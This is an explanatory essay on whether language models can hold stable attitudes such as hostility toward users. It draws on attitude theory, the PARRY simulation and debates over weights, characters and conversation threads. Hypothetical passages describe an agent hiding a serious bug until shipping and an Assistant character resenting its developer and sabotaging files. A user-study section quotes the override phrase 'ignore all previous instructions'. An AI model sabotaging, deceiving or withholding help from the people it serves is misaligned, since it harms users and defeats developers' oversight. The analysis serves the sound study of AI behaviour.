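# Whether learned AI systems hold stable attitudes such as hostility toward users

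## What it means to say that an AI system is hostile to its users

An AI system is hostile to its users, in the ordinary sense, if it tends to harm, obstruct or disparage them, and not just because doing so serves some other end. People have made this claim about chatbots (a well-known case is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which berated some of its early users in 2023) and about AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as talk. They say that a model "hates" someone, resents the people it works for or looks down on rival systems. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that produce text. The claim is hard to check because these models acquired their behaviour from training on data, not from rules that someone wrote down.

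Someone who says "this model is hostile to its users" might mean only that the model produced a nasty reply. That is a claim about a piece of text, and a transcript can settle it. The stronger claim is that something lasting produced the reply and would show up again with other users and other tasks, possibly in forms less visible than an insult.

The two claims lead to different predictions. If a coding agent insults a user who has spent an hour goading it, the next user probably has little to fear. If the agent has a settled tendency against users, polite users should expect trouble too, though it might take the form of careless work or withheld information rather than rudeness. The two problems also need different fixes. A developer can delete a bad instruction in a minute, but a tendency that came from training may need more training to remove. The distinction also raises the moral question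 of whether the system has a point of view that matters. If a system really resented its users, it would make sense to ask what it resented and whether the resentment was justified.

### Attitudes and episodes

Hostility is a kind of attitude, and philosophers and psychologists use that word in overlapping but different ways.

For many philosophers, an attitude is a mental state that relates a subject to a proposition, something that can be true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the examples of Galileo believing that the earth moves and Pia hoping that it will rain. In another of its examples, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party. Anyone who knows this will predict that he stays away. This everyday reasoning is a large part of the appeal of calling a machine hostile, because a real attitude would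 support predictions about situations that nobody has yet seen.

Psychologists usually mean something narrower by "attitude". Eagly and Chaiken first defined it in 1993 as a psychological tendency expressed by "evaluating a particular entity with some degree of favor or disfavor". In *Attitudes*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues call this perhaps the most conventional of the field's hundreds of definitions. Eagly and Chaiken distinguish the inner tendency from the responses that express it. A grimace, a low rating and a refusal to shake hands may all express the same dislike. A chatbot's insult is likewise a response, and an observer may or may not be justified in inferring a tendency from it.

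An attitude, broadly defined, is a mental state in which a subject stands in some relation (believing, wanting, hating, trusting) to an object. The object can be a proposition, a person or a thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of loving Mary, where there may be no proposition that captures what one loves about her. Hostility toward users also has people as its object.

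A standing attitude is one that a subject has even when it is not active. A person can dislike a colleague while asleep, for example. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. Her belief is "occurrent" while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath and "standing" when her mind is elsewhere. An episode is a passing state with a beginning and an end, such as a driver's anger at being cut off by another car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists panic as an occurrence and hostility as a disposition, and includes anger among the short-lived emotions. People can be furious with a friend without being hostile to them, and can be hostile to a neighbour for twenty years while seldom losing their temper.

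Albarracin and colleagues argue that attitudes need not be stable. A person asked about strawberry ice cream may recall an established liking for it or form a judgment on the spot from whatever is in mind. They count both as attitudes, partly because a stricter definition would exclude much of the field's research, in which experimenters record only temporary changes on an attitude scale. By that standard, a model that formed a low opinion of a user in one conversation, and kept no trace of it afterwards, could qualify as having had an attitude. People who call a model hostile normally mean more than that, and anyone who claims that its attitude is stable has to show that separately.

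Van Teffelen, Lobbestael and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the hierarchical structure of self-reported hostility*, complain that researchers often use hostility, anger and aggression interchangeably. An old and influential scheme from the psychologist Arnold Buss, which Emelin and Enikolopov (2025) summarise in *Hostility and Cognitive Complexity*, treats anger as the emotional part, aggression as the behavioural part and hostility as the cognitive part. The claim that an AI system is hostile to its users needs something close to this cognitive sense. Hostility in this sense is a standing attitude against a particular object. It shows in tendencies to harm, thwart or disparage that object, and not only as a means to something else. A chess player, for example, can thwart an opponent in order to win without being hostile. This definition leaves open whether hostility must also involve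 feeling.

### PARRY, a program with a number for anger

In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his group at Stanford built a simulation of a paranoid patient that became known as PARRY. Much of the question of whether this program was hostile could be answered by looking up a value. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) describes the imaginary patient as a 28-year-old post office clerk who had attacked a bookmaker over an unpaid bet and now believed that the bookmaker's underworld connections might have him injured or killed. An interviewer typed questions at a teletype, as a psychiatrist might ask them, and the program typed back.

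The program searched each incoming sentence for signs of ill will and kept three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust, on a scale from 0 to 20. Fear and anger started at either 0 or 10, mistrust at 0 or 15. A physical threat raised fear; an insult or an attempt at control raised anger. The size of the rise depended on how much room was left on the scale:

new level = old level + r × (20 − old level)

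Here r is a fraction that depends on the provocation. The same insult adds less anger when the program is already angry. To illustrate, suppose r is 0.5. A first insult then raises anger from 0 to 10, and a second one straight afterwards raises it from 10 to 15.

After each exchange, the program also subtracted 1 from anger, 0.3 from fear and 0.05 from mistrust. With a resting level of 0 and no further provocation, anger would fall from 10 to 0 in ten exchanges and fear in 34. Mistrust would take 200, but in practice it could not fall to 0, because every rise in fear or anger raised both mistrust and, by a smaller amount, its minimum level. An interviewer who had once upset the program therefore always left it more mistrustful than before. Colby and colleagues called fear and anger "fluid" variables and mistrust a "sticky" one. They admitted that they had chosen the numbers somewhat arbitrarily.

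These levels determined the program's replies. With high fear it answered questions with suspicious questions, and at the extreme it ended the interview. With high anger and less fear it replied with an attack, ignoring what the interviewer had typed. A compliment lowered the levels if mistrust was low or moderate, but raised anger if mistrust was high. In one published interview, the interviewer remarks that the patient seems hostile, and the program answers that some of his remarks are annoying. When he apologises, it replies, "FORGET THE EXCUSES, YOU GUYS ARE ALL ALIKE." *The Central Processes of the Model* (1974), a draft book chapter by Colby, describes how the program used the state of its variables to choose from stored lists of replies with labels such as "hostile", "defensive" and "guarded".

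Is that hostility, or just a stock of rude sentences? Critics at the time pressed the point, and Colby (1974), in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, called it a weighty one. His answer was an experiment. When a program picked replies at random from a list of paranoid-sounding responses, psychiatrists gave it a mean score of 5.94 for thought disorder on a scale from 0 to 9. Real patients scored 2.99 and a version of PARRY 3.78. So the rules for choosing a sentence did some of the work, and the sentences alone did not account for the performance. (The scale measured disordered thinking and not hostility, so this is evidence about the method more than about the anger.)

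In the terms used above, PARRY's anger behaved like an episode and its mistrust more like a standing attitude, though only within a session. *Can Expert Judges … Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients from a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes?* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) notes that every interview began from the same starting conditions, so PARRY could not hold a grudge against an interviewer who came back the next day. PARRY also kept no record of whom each variable was about. Talk of the Mafia raised the same fear variable as a threat from the interviewer did.

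Colby and Hilf also tested whether experts could tell the program from a patient on paper. They sent out pairs of transcripts, one from a real paranoid patient and one from PARRY. Of the 41 psychiatrists who replied, 21 identified the program correctly, as did 32 of 67 computer scientists. Both results are close to chance. The test was fairly easy for the program, since the judges only read interviews that others had conducted, and Colby and Hilf conceded that the program would fail if experts in both fields could question it themselves. Still, the judges could not tell from the transcripts whether a man's delusions or three variables had produced the words. With PARRY this hardly mattered, because an interviewer could display the program's internal workings on a console during the conversation. It remains debatable whether a number labelled "anger" is anger, but people knew that PARRY had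 such a number and what changed it.

### What is different about a language model

Nobody wrote such a number into a learned system. A language model may or may not contain something that does a similar job, and an observer has to infer whether it does. Knowing how people make and use these models helps show where to look.

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units with a numerical weight on each connection. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from websites, books, articles and other sources, often trillions of words. The network writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process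 with the longer text. After pretraining, it can plausibly continue almost any kind of document, including a quarrel, but it does not reliably follow instructions. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on sample prompts with good responses, and then on people's rankings of its answers, to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless.

Training produces one set of weights, which is the same for everyone. Thousands of people can talk to a model with these weights at once, and in ordinary use their conversations do not change the weights. Conversations differ in the text that the model receives. The context window is the stretch of text that a model can take in at one time, and it normally holds the conversation so far. It often begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator, which is the company or person that deploys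 the model. The user is the person who talks to the model. Many products also have stored memory, which means that the system saves notes from one conversation and reads them back into the context window in a later one.

PARRY's mistrust was stored in one place, but something comparable in a language model could have several sources. A tendency to belittle users could be in the weights, where it might affect everyone who uses the model. An operator could have asked for a sneering tone in the system prompt. The tone could also build up over a long quarrel and disappear when the user starts a new conversation. Or a note in stored memory ("this user is rude and wastes time") could bring it back the following week, as a kind of grudge that PARRY could not hold. A user who sees only the reply usually cannot tell which of these has happened.

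Neither a language model's training objective nor its hostile words are enough to establish whether it is hostile to its users. The argument that a model only predicts words, and so cannot be hostile, is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy". It treats the objective that shaped the system in training as a full account of what the system does, and it ignores the other objectives pursued in post-training. Hostile words are not proof of hostility either. Millière and Buckner warn that performance on a task is only defeasible evidence of an underlying competence, and that a trivial change in wording can make an apparent ability disappear. They are writing about abilities, such as reasoning, but the same caution applies to attitudes. If a model disparages a user under one phrasing of a request and is friendly under another, the first reply is weak evidence of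 a standing attitude. Millière and Buckner recommend controlled experiments with new material and study of the internal mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

Experiments of that kind need a definite claim to test, so the first step is to specify who holds the attitude, what kind of attitude it is, and what it is directed toward. The next is to decide whether the holder is the weights, the assistant character that users meet, or a single conversation, since these last for different lengths of time. Two conceptual questions follow, namely what such a thing must have or do to hold any attitude, and whether hostility in particular requires emotion. Once those are answered, one can ask whether the behaviour stays the same under repetition and rewording, what experiments have found about how models treat users, rival systems and people in general, and whether anything inside a model corresponds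 to a lasting attitude. Even then, a hostile reply may have another cause, such as an operator's instruction or a role the user asked the model to play, and researchers should rule out those explanations before accepting the claim.

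## Stating the claim: who holds the attitude, of what kind, toward what

An attitude has a subject, a relation and an object, and changing any of them makes it a different attitude. If Ana distrusts her bank, it doesn't follow that Ben distrusts it, that Ana hates it or that Ana distrusts her landlord, and evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for the others.

In symbols, R(S, O) means that subject S stands in relation R to object O, so Ana's attitude is Distrusts(Ana, the bank). Alex Grzankowski's *A Relational Theory of Non-Propositional Attitudes* extends this treatment from beliefs to attitudes such as fear and love, whose objects are often not propositions. One reason to treat attitudes as relations is that doing so helps explain ordinary inferences. For example, if John fears Sally and Jones loves Sally, then John fears someone Jones loves. This inference would be hard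 to explain if "fearing Sally" were a single property with no parts that another attitude could share.

R(S, O) leaves out when the attitude holds and under what conditions. A claim that an attitude is stable needs both:

R(S, O, t, c) for every time t in T and every circumstance c in C

T might be one conversation or six months. C might be polite requests for help with code, or everything that users ask. PARRY's mistrust lasted if T was a single interview, but not if T was any longer. A standing attitude doesn't have to show at every moment in T, so a tester has to pick circumstances in which it should show if it exists. "Every" is probably too strict in practice, since people who hate each other sometimes share a joke, so a tester might settle for a stated proportion of cases.

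S, the holder of the attitude, is usually easy to identify when it is a person, but with a language model, "the chatbot" might mean the weights, the character or a single conversation. Here, "the chatbot" means whichever of these turns out to hold the attitude, if any does.

### Hostility and its neighbours

According to Brudholm (2010), in *Hatred as an Attitude*, it is not clear whether hatred is an emotion, an attitude, a sentiment or a passion. It is easier to tell hostility from similar relations by asking what each disposes its holder to do.

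Aristotle's *Rhetoric* distinguishes anger from hatred. Anger responds to an offence, fades with time and can turn into pity. An angry man wants his victim to feel pain, whereas a hater wants to do harm and does not mind whether the victim feels it. Hatred does not fade or turn into pity, and it needs no offence, because people can hate someone merely for what they take that person's character to be. *Why We Hate* (Fischer, Halperin and colleagues, 2018) similarly argues that people hate others more for who they are than for what they do, and that hate aims to eliminate its target. The evidence is limited, however, as *Hate* (2022), which reports five studies of how American adults understand the word, describes a fair amount of theorising but little data on whether hate differs from other negative emotions. Hostility, as defined earlier, doesn't have to go as far as wanting to eliminate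 anyone.

Contempt disposes its holder to reject and exclude. *Emotions as pragmatic and epistemic actions* describes research by Fischer and Roseman in which anger led to attack in the short term but tended toward reconciliation in the long term, while contempt led to rejection in both. Fischer and Giner-Sorolla (2015) point out that contempt can be a passing emotion or a lasting sentiment, so duration alone doesn't distinguish it from hostility.

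Someone who distrusts a person checks on them and guards against them. Rivals thwart each other, but only where both want something that only one can have, and Aristotle includes rivals among the people we may like. Disapproval is usually about something a person has done, and someone who disapproves can still help them.

Suppose an AI agent reviews a programmer's code. If it disapproves of a change, it might reject the change because of a security hole and then help fix it. If it distrusts the programmer, it might run every test twice. If it has contempt for the programmer, it might write one-line reviews that never explain anything. Something like anger might lead it to write a harsh review after an insult and a normal one after an apology. If it is hostile, its review might well be the most polite of the five. But it might notice a serious bug and keep quiet until the product ships, even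 though it gains nothing from the delay.

### Hating the user and wanting the user to fail

Wanting the user to fail and hating the user have different kinds of object. A hostile chatbot might want the user to fail. The object of that want is the proposition that the user fails, and the user's failure would satisfy it. Hatred of the user has a person as its object, and nothing satisfies it in that sense. Grzankowski (2016) makes the same point about love in *Attitudes Towards Objects*, where he argues that we cannot sensibly ask when John's love for Sally is accurate or satisfied.

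Grzankowski's own account of such attitudes, applied to hatred, is:

S hates O if and only if S stands in the hates* relation to a representation of O

Like a name, the representation refers to O but is neither true nor false. Hates* is a technical term for whatever the subject must do with that representation to hate O. On one version, certain things tend to activate the representation, which then tends to cause certain effects, such as avoiding or disparaging O. The hatred is directed at the person, not the representation, just as someone who fears a basketball player does not fear a concept. If this is right, PARRY could not have been angry *at* its interviewer in the full sense, because it kept no record of whom its anger was about.

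Propositionalists hold that all attitudes are at bottom attitudes to propositions, so that hating someone must come down to wanting, believing or hating *that* something is so. A simple attempt would be:

S hates O if and only if S wants O to come to harm

But a boxer may be fond of the opponent he wants to knock out. Adding "for its own sake" to the definition excludes the boxer, but not someone who feels no hatred and thinks a fraudster deserves prison simply for being guilty. The definition also seems to leave out a woman who hates her brother but only wants never to hear of him again.

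Another proposed analysis is that S hates O if S hates something about O. This fails too, because people can hate that their friends are ill without hating their friends. Grzankowski's *Not All Attitudes Are Propositional!* gives a similar counterexample for liking, in which Obama liked that Osama bin Laden was dead but did not like bin Laden.

Hatred may be a bundle of propositional attitudes. Sinhababu (2015), in *Advantages of Propositionalism*, suggests that love may be a rich collection of them, including wanting the beloved to be happy for its own sake. Hatred could likewise include wanting the hated person to be unhappy for its own sake. Grzankowski argues against the bundle view with the example of Jim, who believes that Jackie is kind, hopes she gets a good job, and likes that she helps the needy, but can't stand her. A propositionalist could reply that being unable to stand her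 must also consist of some such attitude, such as wanting to be out of the room when she is in it.

Grzankowski's most elaborate case starts from an experiment on young great kiskadees, hand-reared so that they had never seen a snake. The birds gave alarm calls at wooden rods painted like a venomous coral snake but not at other rods. So it seems that a creature can fear something without ever having had an episode of fear. Grzankowski then imagines Adam and Barry, who have led identical lives, have never met a snake and report all the same beliefs and desires. Only Adam's ancestors evolved among deadly snakes, and if someone produced a snake, only Adam would panic. Grzankowski concludes that Adam already fears snakes, although no belief or desire distinguishes him from Barry.

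Sinhababu replies that Adam's fright would grow as a snake came closer, but not if the snake coiled itself into the shape of a "d". So Adam fears *being near* snakes, which is a proposition after all. Sinhababu argues more broadly that naming an object doesn't explain behaviour. Jenny and Charles both desire Johnny Depp, but Jenny wants to make love to him and Charles, a cannibal, wants to eat him. On this view, "Charles desires Depp" is shorthand that works when the listener can fill in the rest. Sinhababu admits he has no general formula for filling it in.

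In reply, Grzankowski's *Limits of Propositionalism* concedes that desire may always be propositional but argues that hatred, fear, liking and love are not. He says he can still appeal to the same propositions as his opponents, since he is only adding another kind of attitude. Attitudes of this kind help explain what people want. For example, John wants to go to the bar because Bill will be there and he hates Bill. If hating Bill were just wanting to go to the bar, this explanation would be empty, like saying that you fear dogs will bite you because you fear dogs will bite you.

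This is a good objection to simple reductions. It is weaker against a large bundle, because a general pattern can explain one instance of itself to some extent. ("He missed the meeting because he always misses meetings" at least rules out a traffic jam.)

Testers can use a point from each side of this dispute without settling it. "It hates the user" predicts little until someone lists what the chatbot would do to the user, as Sinhababu's argument implies. And if the only evidence of hostility is that an agent sabotaged a file, hostility explains little about the sabotage, so the evidence has to include other behaviour.

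### Who "the user" is

David Lewis opens *Attitudes de dicto and de se* (1979) by hearing the patter of little feet around his house and expecting Bruce, a particular cat. In another house, he might expect a cat but no particular one. Hatred doesn't seem to work in this second way. *Limits of Propositionalism* points out that a person can want a horse without wanting any particular one, but that someone who hates a horse must hate some particular horse. So if a chatbot hates a user, it makes sense to ask which user it hates.

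The plural is looser. "It hates its users" could be about several objects:

- this person, Ana, whatever she happens to be doing
- whoever occupies the role of user at the moment
- people of a certain kind, such as beginners or people who swear
- human beings in general, whether they use the system or not

Theorists disagree about which of these hatred can have as its object. Aristotle thought that anger is always at an individual, while hatred can also be of a class, such as thieves or informers. Salice argues that to hate people is to target them as the individuals they are. On the opposing view, which Thomas Szanto defends in *In hate we trust*, hatred has a vague, overgeneralising focus and typically turns its target into a collective. If Salice is right, a chatbot that treated all users badly, whoever they were, would not strictly hate any of them. It could still be hostile to them in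 the sense used here, which allows a role or a group to be the object. (Grzankowski sets aside general cases such as loving dogs, though he sees no reason why his account couldn't cover them.)

A tester can investigate whether an attitude is directed at a person or a role by changing who fills each role. If the system treats Ana badly both when she is the user and when she is the operator, the object may be Ana. If the bad treatment stays with the user role even when another AI agent fills it, the object is more likely to be the role. Ana can be the object only if something identifies her to the system, such as her name or a note in stored memory.

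An attitude toward someone can also depend on how that person is described. In Grzankowski's example, Lex Luthor fears Superman but not Clark Kent, because he doesn't know that they are the same man. Similarly, a coding agent might disparage "whoever wrote this file" while being courteous to the user, not knowing that the user wrote it. Telling the agent who the author is would show whether its opinion of the author carries over to the user.

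### What goes wrong when a measurement leaves out the object

The best illustration is hostility from people toward models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examines 777,453 English conversations with 25 models. The conversations are from 2023 and come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset collected from a chatbot demo and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models.

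Two detectors scanned about 1.5 million user messages. The first was a lexicon, a list of text patterns meant to find hostility and pressure aimed at the assistant, including second-person insults, threats and phrases like "ignore all previous instructions". The second was a group of harassment and hate labels from OpenAI's moderation system, which flag toxic content whether or not it is aimed at the assistant.

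The lexicon flagged 31,755 messages and the moderation labels flagged 16,484, but both flagged only 3,240, about 7% of the messages flagged by either. The two agreed on roughly 97% of all messages, almost entirely because neither flagged most of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was only 0.12.

Zeng and colleagues had a language model judge samples of the flagged messages. Of the 223 that only the moderation labels had flagged, 8.1% were aimed at the assistant. Most of the rest asked the assistant to produce something toxic, such as a racist joke. A person who asks for a racist joke may have an ugly attitude, but not toward the assistant.

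Only about 40% of the lexicon's hits were genuine, and for profanity the figure was 11.5%. The lexicon did best on attempts to override the model's instructions, at 82%, but these are doubtful evidence of hostility, since someone who types "ignore all previous instructions" wants the model to do something and may have nothing against it. After correcting for errors, Zeng and colleagues estimate that users mistreated the assistant in 0.90% of their messages. They avoid calling this a rate of hostility, partly because about half of the lexicon's genuine hits were coercion or requests for explicit content. The estimate also comes from people trying out models in 2023 and may be far off for ordinary use.

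Attempts to coerce the model were most common in the first message, whereas swearing, insults and threats rose from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. The dataset has no user identifiers, so it cannot show whether anyone stayed hostile from one conversation to the next. Harassment was 13 times as common in conversations with the most harassed model as with the least, but most of the variation between models was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied. Comparing the raw rates at which models insult their users could mislead in the same way, because some models may attract more people who goad them. Sending every model the same messages would be a fairer comparison.

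A moderation filter would do no better at finding hostility *from* a model. It would flag a villain's threats in a story the user requested, and it would allow a polite answer that left out the one step the user needed.

### "The chatbot hates its users"

Suppose Ana asks a phone company's chatbot for a refund three times, and it tells her that people like her never read the terms. She posts a screenshot with the caption "this thing hates its users". Her caption could mean several things.

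| Claim | Written out | What would verify it |
|---|---|---|
| It is hostile to Ana | Hostile(chatbot, Ana) | Over several conversations, it treats her worse than other people who send the same messages, but only when a name or saved note identifies her |
| It is hostile to whoever is using it | Hostile(chatbot, whoever is the user) | It works against anyone in the user's place, including another AI agent, and stops when the same person appears as the operator |
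| It is hostile to customers who complain | Hostile(chatbot, complaining customers) | Adding a complaint to an otherwise identical request gets the customer worse help |
| It is hostile to humans | Hostile(chatbot, humans) | It also works against people it only reads about, and treats an AI agent better than a human in the user's place |
| It wants its users to fail | Wants(chatbot, that its users fail) | Given two equally easy answers, it regularly picks the one that leaves the problem unsolved, with nothing else to gain |
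| It looks down on its users | Contempt(chatbot, its users) | It is dismissive and cuts conversations short, but does not go out of its way to harm anyone |

The screenshot is compatible with all six claims but doesn't establish any of them. To claim stability in any of the six cases, Ana would also have to specify T and C, for example three months for T, and billing questions, technical faults and cancellations for C.

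Some of these tests are easy to get wrong. An AI agent in the user's place will probably write tidier messages than an annoyed customer, so if the chatbot treats the agent better, it may be responding to the writing. The tester should send the same text in both cases and change only what the chatbot learns about the sender. If the company has told the chatbot to avoid paying refunds, it may obstruct Ana only to avoid paying, which would not be hostility under any of the descriptions in the table. To check for this, a tester could ask it, on Ana's behalf, for something that costs the company nothing, such as how to turn off her voicemail.

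## Which thing would hold the attitude: the weights, the character or the conversation

Suppose Ana is right that something at the phone company is hostile to her. It might be the weights, the character, the conversation, the machine that handled her messages, or an agent that keeps notes on her. Which of these it is determines how long the hostility could last and who else should worry about it.

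### Five candidates

The weights remain the same weights as long as the numbers in them don't change. Copies in different data centres are the same weights, much as copies of a novel are the same novel. An attitude in the weights could last as long as the developer keeps the model in service. Further training produces different weights, strictly speaking, but a small adjustment could easily leave the attitude in place.

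A hardware instance is a particular set of chips running the weights. It lasts until someone switches it off or loads a different model onto it, and any attitude of its own could last no longer.

A conversation persists because each reply builds on the text so far. Any attitude it held could last an hour, or months if the user keeps returning to it.

With a character, a set of traits stays the same, such as how it talks and what it values. But if Ana and Ben both talk to the company's cheerful assistant, it isn't obvious whether they have met one character or two with the same personality. A single character's attitude could last as long as the model does, but if there are two characters, neither can hold a grudge beyond its own conversation.

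Finally, an agent with stored memory is a series of threads linked by saved notes. It could outlast the weights, since the company can replace the model and keep the notes. That makes it the most natural candidate to hold a years-long grudge against Ana in particular, provided the notes preserve enough to bring the grudge back.

### Chalmers's argument for threads

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if an observer could suitably interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, and quasi-desires are defined the same way. Some philosophers think that real belief is no more than this, but Chalmers's definition doesn't require them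 to be right. He admits that a system can easily qualify as having quasi-beliefs, in a passage quoted by Congdon (2025) in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. Even a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain layout.

Chalmers concludes that we are talking to the thread by ruling out the alternatives. His criteria, as listed in *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), are that the thing we talk to should actually process our messages, persist through the conversation, form a single unified system, and have coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have. The model defined by the weights does badly on these criteria because it is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts.

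Hardware is no better a candidate, because a service might send Ana's first request to New York, her second to Texas and her third to California, while each machine also handles other people's conversations. So Chalmers considers the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. But some services switch models partway through, for example to a slower one for a hard question, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a series of instances in which each one's successor receives the conversation so far and continues it.

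A thread may be a real thing even if it is spread across many machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, an online essay, recounts Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart. Many machines around the world keep the cart going, but people still treat it as real because a customer can put things in it and find them there later.

Beckmann and Butlin agree with much of this but think that a different model would be a different mind. They point out that when Claude, Anthropic's language model, was asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the line, and this representation guided the words that followed. If the service switched models after "His hunger", the new model would receive those two words but not that representation, and might finish with a different rhyme. Hostility could be lost in the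 same way. If a model had begun a friendly-looking set of instructions and was going to leave out the last step, its replacement would receive only the friendly beginning and might well include the step. Any insults already in the text would still reach the new model, which could continue them.

Congdon accepts the thread as an answer to the question of what we are talking to, but objects that "quasi" puts off the question people care about. On Chalmers's definition, even ELIZA, a very simple 1960s chatbot, quasi-desires to know more about the person typing. Congdon argues that philosophers must eventually decide whether a language model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. He also points out that an instruction to play a villain can instantly reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, which makes the concept less useful.

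The postponement does little harm if Ana only wants to know what to expect. If she can predict that the chatbot will mislead her again next week by treating it as hostile, she should go elsewhere, whether its hostility is real or "quasi". The postponement matters more if she wants to know whether the chatbot has a grievance that deserves an answer, since a Roomba could meet Chalmers's standard for desire without having any grievances. The villain example seems to be more of a problem for stability than for "quasi". An attitude that one instruction can reverse may still be a quasi-attitude, but it holds only when nobody gives that instruction.

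### Does anything persist through a conversation?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting companion or assistant is an illusion. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), he argues that each step of a conversation is processed separately, perhaps in Vancouver, then Virginia, then Texas. Many current models also send different inputs through different sub-networks. According to Birch, only a written record connects the steps. He compares this to a doctor who hands patients over to a new doctor at every appointment, along with full transcripts, and wrongly insists that they are still seeing the same person.

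Birch allows that a single step might involve mental states, but he denies that anything lasts from one step to the next as a person does. In his view, users project a lasting character onto the text, much as people watching a film of moving triangles see figures with goals. If he is right, Ana's chatbot can't have resented her from her first request to her third, because no single subject lasted that long.

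Keeling and Street (2026) first reply, in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, that real doctors have different brains, and a transcript doesn't change that. But if the second doctor were an exact functional duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions, the two would presumably be psychologically continuous. Two running copies of one model are duplicates of this kind. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* adds that a doctor's state of mind also depends on things that aren't in the notes, such as a morning coffee, whereas the model receives only the text.

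Keeling and Street's main argument is that the character is a pattern in the conversation between model and user, so Birch is wrong to look for it inside the model. They borrow the idea of a "real pattern" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A pattern is real if describing it captures what happens more efficiently than listing every physical detail.

Keeling and Street use a game of Dungeons & Dragons to show when a character counts as a mind. Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the Queen's behaviour from her love of courtly order. But he can predict the game at least as well from Roberta's own mind, including her wish to keep the game going, so he doesn't need to count the Queen as an extra mind. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character has no equivalent of Roberta behind it, because the underlying model has no coherent psychology of its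 own and several models may produce the character in turn.

They also argue that the user is not simply pretending. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man, Chuck, befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and each predicted Wilson's moods without consulting the other, they would have no reason to agree. But two people who predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request can check their predictions against what it does. A character's earlier exchanges can also shape its later behaviour. If a user scolds it for being condescending, it may apologise more profusely the next time, and it need not matter which machine generates the apology.

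This is a good answer to Birch's point about data centres, because the location of the chips makes no difference to what the character is disposed to do, as long as the same weights continue the same text. It also answers the charge of projection well and suggests a test. Researchers could ask several people to predict a chatbot's next moves, telling some to assume it is hostile to the user and others to assume it is merely careless. If the first group regularly predicts better, the hostility is more than something Ana reads into the text.

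Keeling and Street are less successful against Birch's claim about continuity. They argue that a useful enough pattern of mental states is a mind, but they don't try to prove the theory behind that step. Someone who thinks resentment must be a lasting inner state will still want to know which state lasted.

Beckmann and Butlin partly answer this question. As a model processes a conversation, it stores internal information about each token and draws on it later. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B, an open model, had drifted into talking like a conscious being. They edited the stored information about the model's own earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged, and then asked, "who are you?" The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the edit and a "language model" all ten times with it.

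So the written record was not the only thing connecting the steps, at least in this one preliminary experiment. When a conversation moves to another server, however, the new server usually rebuilds the stored information from the transcript, and the same model will produce almost exactly the same states. Birch could say these are new states that resemble the old ones, and it's hard to see what experiment would prove him wrong. This may not matter to Ana, since a grudge that returned at every step would harm her as much as one that lasted throughout.

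### The character and whatever plays it

If the attitude belongs to the character, one might ask who is playing the character. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) treats a chatbot's conversation as role play by a system that can take on many parts. Beckmann and Butlin point out that this could be a reason to deny that any individual is there, because the model is too unlike a person and its characters are too short-lived. A hostile reply would then be a hostile part, and there would be no one who hates the user, just as no one in a theatre company has to hate Othello to perform the play.

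In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at Anthropic, suggest that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many kinds of people and fictional figures, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mainly deal with this character. The researchers think that it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the model itself, but that it makes sense to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a story.

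They apply this to resentment. The Assistant is human-like, so the model might portray it as believing that people have mistreated it, for example by making it do menial work it never agreed to, and as resenting its developer or humanity as a result. The Assistant might then sabotage the developer in revenge. The resentment would belong to the character, but the sabotage would be real, because a character with access to a company's files can delete them.

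Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything the system does. On one view, the model is a neutral engine, like an operating system, and all the goals belong to its characters. On another, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with goals of its own, and the Assistant is its mask. An intermediate view adds a "router", a simple mechanism that picks which character to use. Training for user engagement, for instance, might produce a router that favours whichever character keeps people talking. If an abrasive character did that best, users could get a lot of abuse even though only the chosen characters were trying to upset them.

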